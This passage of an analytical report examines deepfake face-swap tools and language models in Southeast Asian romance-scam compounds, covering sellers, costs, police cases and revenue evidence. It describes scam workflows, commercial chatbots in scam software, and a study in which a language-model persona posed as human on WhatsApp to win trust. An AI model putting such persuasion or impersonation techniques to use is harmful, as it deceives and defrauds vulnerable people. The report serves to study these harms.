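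WIRED also reported confiscated passports and rooms set aside for the calls. A model can therefore earn far more than the workers who type the messages and still be unable to leave. Other models can leave. Remina was free to look for another employer, and analysts told Le that more applicants for scam jobs in general now come voluntarily. Models also do not have to work in a compound. FrankonFraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes a Telegram service that rents out "substitute" video models by monthly subscription to people who run scams alone.

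The chat worker and the model have to coordinate so that, with the software, they pass for one person. For weeks the target knows only the chat worker, who may not speak the target's language. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) reported a ban on accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short messages in Japanese, Chinese and English. When the target asks for a call, the worker needs to tell the model what the persona has claimed about herself and what the target has confided. The software gives the model the face from the photographs. She chats for a few minutes, and then the worker resumes writing as someone the target believes they have seen. The weak point is often the conversation. Even with a flawless swap, a caller can give the scam away by forgetting the name of the target's daughter or by speaking far worse English than in her messages.

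### From advertisements to victims

Public evidence shows that Haotian sold its program, but not that anyone used it on a victim. Cox bought the program, and two companies traced payments for it. Chainalysis found heavy traffic between Haotian's wallets and those of Huione's payment arm, money launderers, and businesses that supply scammers with translation and image editing. These payments don't identify who later answered a video call. Haotian's staff also sent Cox a picture of a WhatsApp video call with the logo of Washington's Metropolitan Police Department. The department told him it had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes, although it had warned in November 2025 about people impersonating its officials on video.

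Erin West, a former prosecutor who now campaigns against the scam industry, told Cox that a case against a software seller would have to prove that the seller knew its customers were committing fraud or deliberately ignored it. Haotian's advertisements would help a prosecutor prove this.

Cambodian police have shown reporters what appears to be seized software. An Associated Press photograph published with Le's article shows journalists trying out "AI software used to manipulate images" at police headquarters in Phnom Penh on 22 September 2026, after an operation against scam centres. The caption does not name the product, and software that manipulates images may not work on live video. Some caution is also needed because the government was advertising its crackdown at the time. Wu (2026), in *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds*, reported that it took journalists around several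 empty compounds that same day and that the prime minister declared the next day that no large compounds were left. Still, officials would gain little by inventing the software, so it is reasonable to count this as a seizure of image-altering software from a scam operation, but not as proof of live face-swapping.

The clearest police account of face-swapping used on victims comes from Hong Kong. In October 2024 officers raided a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit in Hung Hom and arrested 27 people. Police said the group had replaced the swindlers' faces with those of attractive women during video calls, according to Lo's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*. Victims in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore lost HK$360 million (US$46 million). The Standard's *Police arrest 27 for deepfake love scams totaling 360m* adds that most of the scammers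 were men, and that police seized training documents, more than 100 phones and a large amount of computer equipment. RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024) reports that the group had been running for more than a year.

Police made these allegations when they announced the arrests, but the claims are specific and describe the kind of call that Haotian advertises. If they are true, a group was using live face swaps in romance scams at about the time UNODC called the software inadequate. The HK$360 million is the group's total take, and The Standard also mentions AI-generated still images, so it is unclear how much of the money depended on video. The group worked from a rented unit in a city with effective police, not from a guarded compound in Southeast Asia.

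Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Requests Extradition of Couple* reported in October 2025 that South Korea wanted Cambodia to hand over a married couple in their thirties. Prosecutors accused them of running a romance scam from Cambodia that began in March 2024, approached more than 100 people through chat apps and took 12 billion won, about $8.8 million. The couple allegedly used "deepfake-generated virtual personas", which could mean personas that talked to victims on live video calls or ones that appeared only in photographs and recorded clips. Even so, this is an accusation that a group in Cambodia used deepfakes on real victims, which is more than anyone has made public about Haotian's customers. *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia* (Connor, 2026) reported that the couple flew home under arrest in January 2026 with 71 other suspects.

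## Whether open tools changed the economics of the scams

People who say that face-swapping software changed the scam business may mean that it increased the takings from each victim, cut labour costs or let new groups enter. They may also mean that open-source code made these changes possible and that paid or closed software would not have. Each claim needs its own evidence, and much of what people cite is about chatbots rather than face swaps.

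### What a video call costs

If a face model earns $6,000 a month, the most that Remina asked for, and takes 100 calls a day for 26 days, each call costs roughly $2.30. At the prices Cox paid, a year's Haotian licence and ten custom faces cost $6,978, or about 22 cents a call at the same call volume.

The software adds roughly a tenth to the cost of a call, and the company still has to pay the person on camera, who is the expensive part. But it lets one caller play ten women, including women whose photographs the company stole. Ten real-face models on the same salary would cost $60,000 a month and, with only 100 calls a day between them, would be idle for most of their shifts.

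That comparison makes the strongest case for face swaps as a way to save labour, but it overstates the saving. Victims don't know each other, so a company can use one real-face model's photographs under a hundred different names. It needs more faces only when targets' tastes differ, when her pictures start to appear in scam warnings, or when she leaves. The risk of her leaving may worry a manager most, because a woman whose face appears in fifty ongoing scams is hard to replace. If the company uses a custom swapped face instead, anyone with a similar head shape can take over.

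Other expenses are much larger. In *The Business of Exploitation*, Amerhauser and Thill (2025) report that people who conduct scams earn $300 to $700 a month, if companies pay them at all, and that Cambodian compounds sell workers to one another for $1,000 to $15,000 each. A trafficking victim described a manager in the Cambodian town of O'Smach who paid the local police $30,000 a month in bribes, or about the price of Haotian's annual licence every two days.

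### Why low spending proves little

Elliptic traced $3.9 million in payments to Haotian over about two years, while UNODC estimates that the region's scam workers bring in $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year. Even if Haotian had received all of that money in one year, it would have received one dollar for every 7,000 to 9,400 the industry took in. Haotian has competitors, and the tracing surely missed some payments, but even a hundred times that amount would be less than 1.5% of the industry's proceeds.

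Face swaps may matter to the scams even if compounds spend little on them. A tool's price depends on what it costs to supply and how many others sell it, so it can be far below what the buyer earns with it. Free code pushes the price down further, and a compound that runs Deep-Live-Cam itself leaves no payment to trace. In phishing, according to Asia Times, a seller of phishing kits called Lighthouse received just over $1.5 million in three years, while a toll-fee scam campaign described in a Google lawsuit took $1 billion over the same length of time.

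The sales also don't show that the effect is large. Amerhauser and Thill put the average transfer in a romance scam at nearly $4,593 in 2023, and victims often send several. A single extra transfer would therefore cover the cost of a licence and one custom face, so a sensible manager would buy them even if the software kept only one scam a year from failing.

### Takings with and without AI

The most quoted evidence that AI raises scam revenue comes from Chainalysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reported that scams with blockchain links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 for those without. Investment Executive explains that Chainalysis identified the AI users from blockchain payments known scammers had made for AI tools.

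These are takings per operation, which could rise because each victim pays more or because there are more victims. Two other Chainalysis figures help to separate these explanations. AI-linked operations received 35.1 transfers a day against 3.89, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Their daily revenue was $4,838 against $518, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates USD17 billion worth of Bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone*. Both ratios are about nine to one, so the AI-linked operations seem to have received many more payments of much the same size. That looks more like the work of translation and bulk messaging than of a face swap that persuades somebody to send a larger sum. (Some of the extra transfers may come from the same victims paying again, and Chainalysis may have used different kinds of average for the two figures.)

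A more serious problem is that large operations buy more of everything. For example, there might be 100 large operations that take $4 million each and 900 small ones that take $400,000 each. If 60% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones bought an AI tool that had no effect on their takings, the buyers would still average about $2.5 million, more than four times the others' average of about $560,000. Investigators also know more wallets belonging to large operations, so they are more likely to find a payment from one to an AI vendor.

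The comparison is also biased in the other direction. A group that uses free face-swapping code, or pays for ChatGPT with a bank card, is counted as having no AI links, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The comparison also cannot measure the effect of open tools, because it identifies AI users only by their payments to vendors. A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first AI purchase. Another would check whether scammers who buy an ordinary service such as web hosting also take 4.5 times as much as those who don't.

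The value of a face swap depends on how many victims would pay only after seeing someone on video. Scammers rarely call any one victim. But based on 34 interviews about AI from late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues list brief face-swapped "verification" calls among the routine uses of synthetic media. "Routine" means that at least three-quarters of interviewees mentioned the category. The category also includes generated images and voices, so fewer may have mentioned face-swapped calls.

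Nobody has published the real figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people ready to invest insist on a video call first. Scammers keep ten of those 20 with excuses and stand-ins, or 16 with a good face swap. Counting the 80 who don't insist on a call, the number who pay rises from 90 to 96, or by about 7%. The gain in money could be larger if cautious people have more savings, and it would be close to nothing for a company that already employs a convincing person to appear on calls without a face swap.

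### Automating the conversation

Compounds could save much more on labour by cutting chat workers than by cutting face models. In the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 260 people, or 87% of staff, did chat work. At $300 to $700 each, their wages would come to between $78,000 and $183,000 a month, before food, guards and the cost of acquiring workers, compared with $6,000 for one face model.

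The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles, such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. All 34 people interviewed about AI in the later period reported that their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish drafts and suggest replies. But no interviewee described a language model that ran the trust-building stage alone. Insiders gave cost as the main reason, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than automated access to the models, though falling prices may have changed that since.

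The team tested whether a language model could do the befriending. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o for summaries and other management tasks. It split long replies into shorter messages, added small typing errors and waited before answering. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app.

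Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) complied with the language model's request and four (18%) with the human's. Participants also gave the language model higher trust scores and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. These results are striking because the models used are now well behind the best available.

The trial is less useful for forecasting how much money people would lose. Ten of the 32 participants dropped out, though for reasons unrelated to the study, and most of the rest had university degrees. The researchers asked participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a scammer has to win a stranger's attention. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings. The human partners promoted a puzzle game and the language model promoted a productivity tool, so some of the gap between them may reflect which app people wanted. Gressel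 and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners lacked the months of practice that real scam workers have and the fear that drives them.

The trial also banned calls, voice notes and video, so although it supports the claim that language models could replace chat workers, it provides no evidence about face swaps. A company that automated every message would still need someone to appear when a victim asked for a video call, unless it also automated the video.

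### Compounds still need people

If software were already replacing workers on a large scale, compounds should need fewer of them. In *A World of Deceit*, Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) estimate that about 300,000 people have been trafficked into the region's compounds, and report that investigators have identified more than 200 compounds in Cambodia. The 300,000 figure is close to the UN human rights office's estimate for everyone working in the region's scam operations, willingly or not, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

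Crackdowns have moved the workforce around more than they have reduced it. KK Park, a compound in Myawaddy, held about 30,000 people in November 2024. Myanmar's military raided and bombed it in the autumn of 2025, but *Myanmar Declares a 'Zero Tolerance' Policy for Cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reported that the fraud went on. According to the Associated Press's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, some devices that had been active in KK Park shortly before the raids were active at a new compound near Hpakalu in January 2026. The device data come from advertising networks and cover only a sample. Satellite images showed 25 compounds in Myanmar that had appeared or grown significantly since the crackdown. Building and expanding that many compounds suggests that the industry still expects to need staff.

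Employers still want people on camera. WIRED's *Models Are Applying to Be the Face of AI Scams* (2026) identified two dozen Telegram channels that had advertised for people to work as AI models in recent months, more than two years after Haotian opened its shop.

This evidence doesn't rule out that AI raised the amount each worker brings in, because an industry that grows fast enough can hire more people and still need fewer for each million dollars it steals. UNODC's estimate of the proceeds can't show whether this happened, because UNODC assumed an average take per worker.

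Operations in Cambodia also seem to be moving into ordinary homes and offices, and Amerhauser and Goodwin expect them to become smaller and more dispersed. The crackdowns are a simpler explanation for this than AI making large workforces unnecessary, since it is easier to hide an operation in an apartment than in a walled compound.

Still, the pressure could make AI more attractive. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) argues that cheap expansion makes operators more willing to risk being caught. Wages may matter as much. A former worker quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (2026) estimated that 40% of the people in his compound were there willingly and earned around $5,000 a month, a figure that may be exaggerated, according to the article. If trafficking became harder and companies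 had to pay wages close to that, a chatbot too expensive to replace a $500 worker could easily be worth buying. Face-swapping, which lets one caller appear as several people, would also be more useful to six people in an apartment than to a compound that can hire several models.

### Do face swaps let new groups in?

Small groups provide the best case for this claim. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe Nigerian criminal networks in South Africa with cells of up to about six people, which reportedly use technology, including deepfakes, to make up for their small size. The AI Incident Database's *Trafficking victims coerced into scam operations* records the arrest in Vietnam of three South Korean men whose network allegedly used deepfake identities in romance scams and took about $1 million in 2024.

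Neither example is clearly a new group that got its start because of face swaps. Black Axe, the largest of the Nigerian networks, has operated in South Africa since at least the early 2000s. The South Korean network reportedly lured people abroad and forced them to work on scams in Cambodia, which requires contacts that software can't provide.

Fraud was also easy to enter before face-swap tools were available. Amerhauser and Goodwin write that a scam needs little more than a worker, an internet connection and "an intent to deceive", and they describe prisoners in Colombia who defraud people by telephone with no sign of AI. A lone scammer who needs a face for a video call can hire a person on Telegram. Growing into a large compound is hard mainly because it requires political protection and reliable money laundering. Face swaps may well help a small group run a more convincing romance scam,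 but there is little evidence that lacking them had kept many groups from starting.

### Closed models in the compounds

The case for blaming open code is strongest for face-swapping. Haotian's program contained InsightFace's inswapper. Digital Today reported that another seller, known as Jinkusu, offered real-time face swaps that used InsightFace to defeat identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency platforms, though it did not link the product to scam compounds.

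Compounds have relied heavily on closed commercial models for their written conversations with victims. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. KT Smart Translation combined ChatGPT with three other translation services to cover more than 100 languages, and had a chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, that helped workers pose as members of a particular profession. The other set, 007TG, included a program for answering victims on 15 platforms and another, CloudSeven, for watching employees' screens. The Associated Press article *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* names ChatGPT as the most prominent model in these tools, followed by Google's Gemini.

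Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, used software of this kind. In *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), a joint investigation by the Associated Press and PBS's FRONTLINE, he says he typically chatted with more than 100 people per shift while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month. His account is good evidence that language software lets one worker reach many people, though there is no comparable count for workers without it. It also shows that a company can automate part of the work and still use violence to make workers do the rest.

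The financial evidence is less direct. The AI Incident Database cites wallet records that link 007TG to at least four scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. That total includes money the networks took by every method they used, and nobody knows how much of it depended on the software. Di Girolamo's code analysis showed which models CloudSeven could call but not which ones its monitoring feature used, and encryption hid part of the messaging program.

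CloudSeven could call more than 20 models or model providers. Besides ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the list includes Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers let people download models. Di Girolamo points out that a scammer who loses access to one model can easily switch to another. Open models therefore gave the compounds a fallback, but closed models were capable and accessible enough for much of the work.

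The owner of a closed model can respond to misuse by banning accounts. OpenAI banned three after the Associated Press shared its findings. InsightFace can object to Haotian's use of inswapper, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### If the code had never been free

Without open code, a seller like Haotian would have had to train its own face-swapping model or license one. Training would have been slower and more expensive, but published research explains the methods, and even $3.9 million in sales would pay for some engineers and computing. A seller with a respectable front company could also plausibly have licensed a commercial model. HiSeven, the Singapore company that probably ran 007TG, obtained AI cloud services through a 2024 agreement with Alibaba Cloud.

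Without free code, face-swap software would probably have arrived later, from fewer sellers and at a higher price. Large compounds could still have afforded it, since five average romance-scam transfers would cover a licence at $20,000 a year, ten times what Haotian charges. Someone working alone from an apartment might have gone without or hired a human model, so free code probably made more difference to small operators than to the compounds.

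The scam industry was already very large before live face swaps were easy to buy. UNODC estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, and Haotian opened its Telegram channel only in October of that year. Losses have grown since then, but the industry has also spread geographically and used language models more, and no published figures separate the effects of these changes from that of face swaps.
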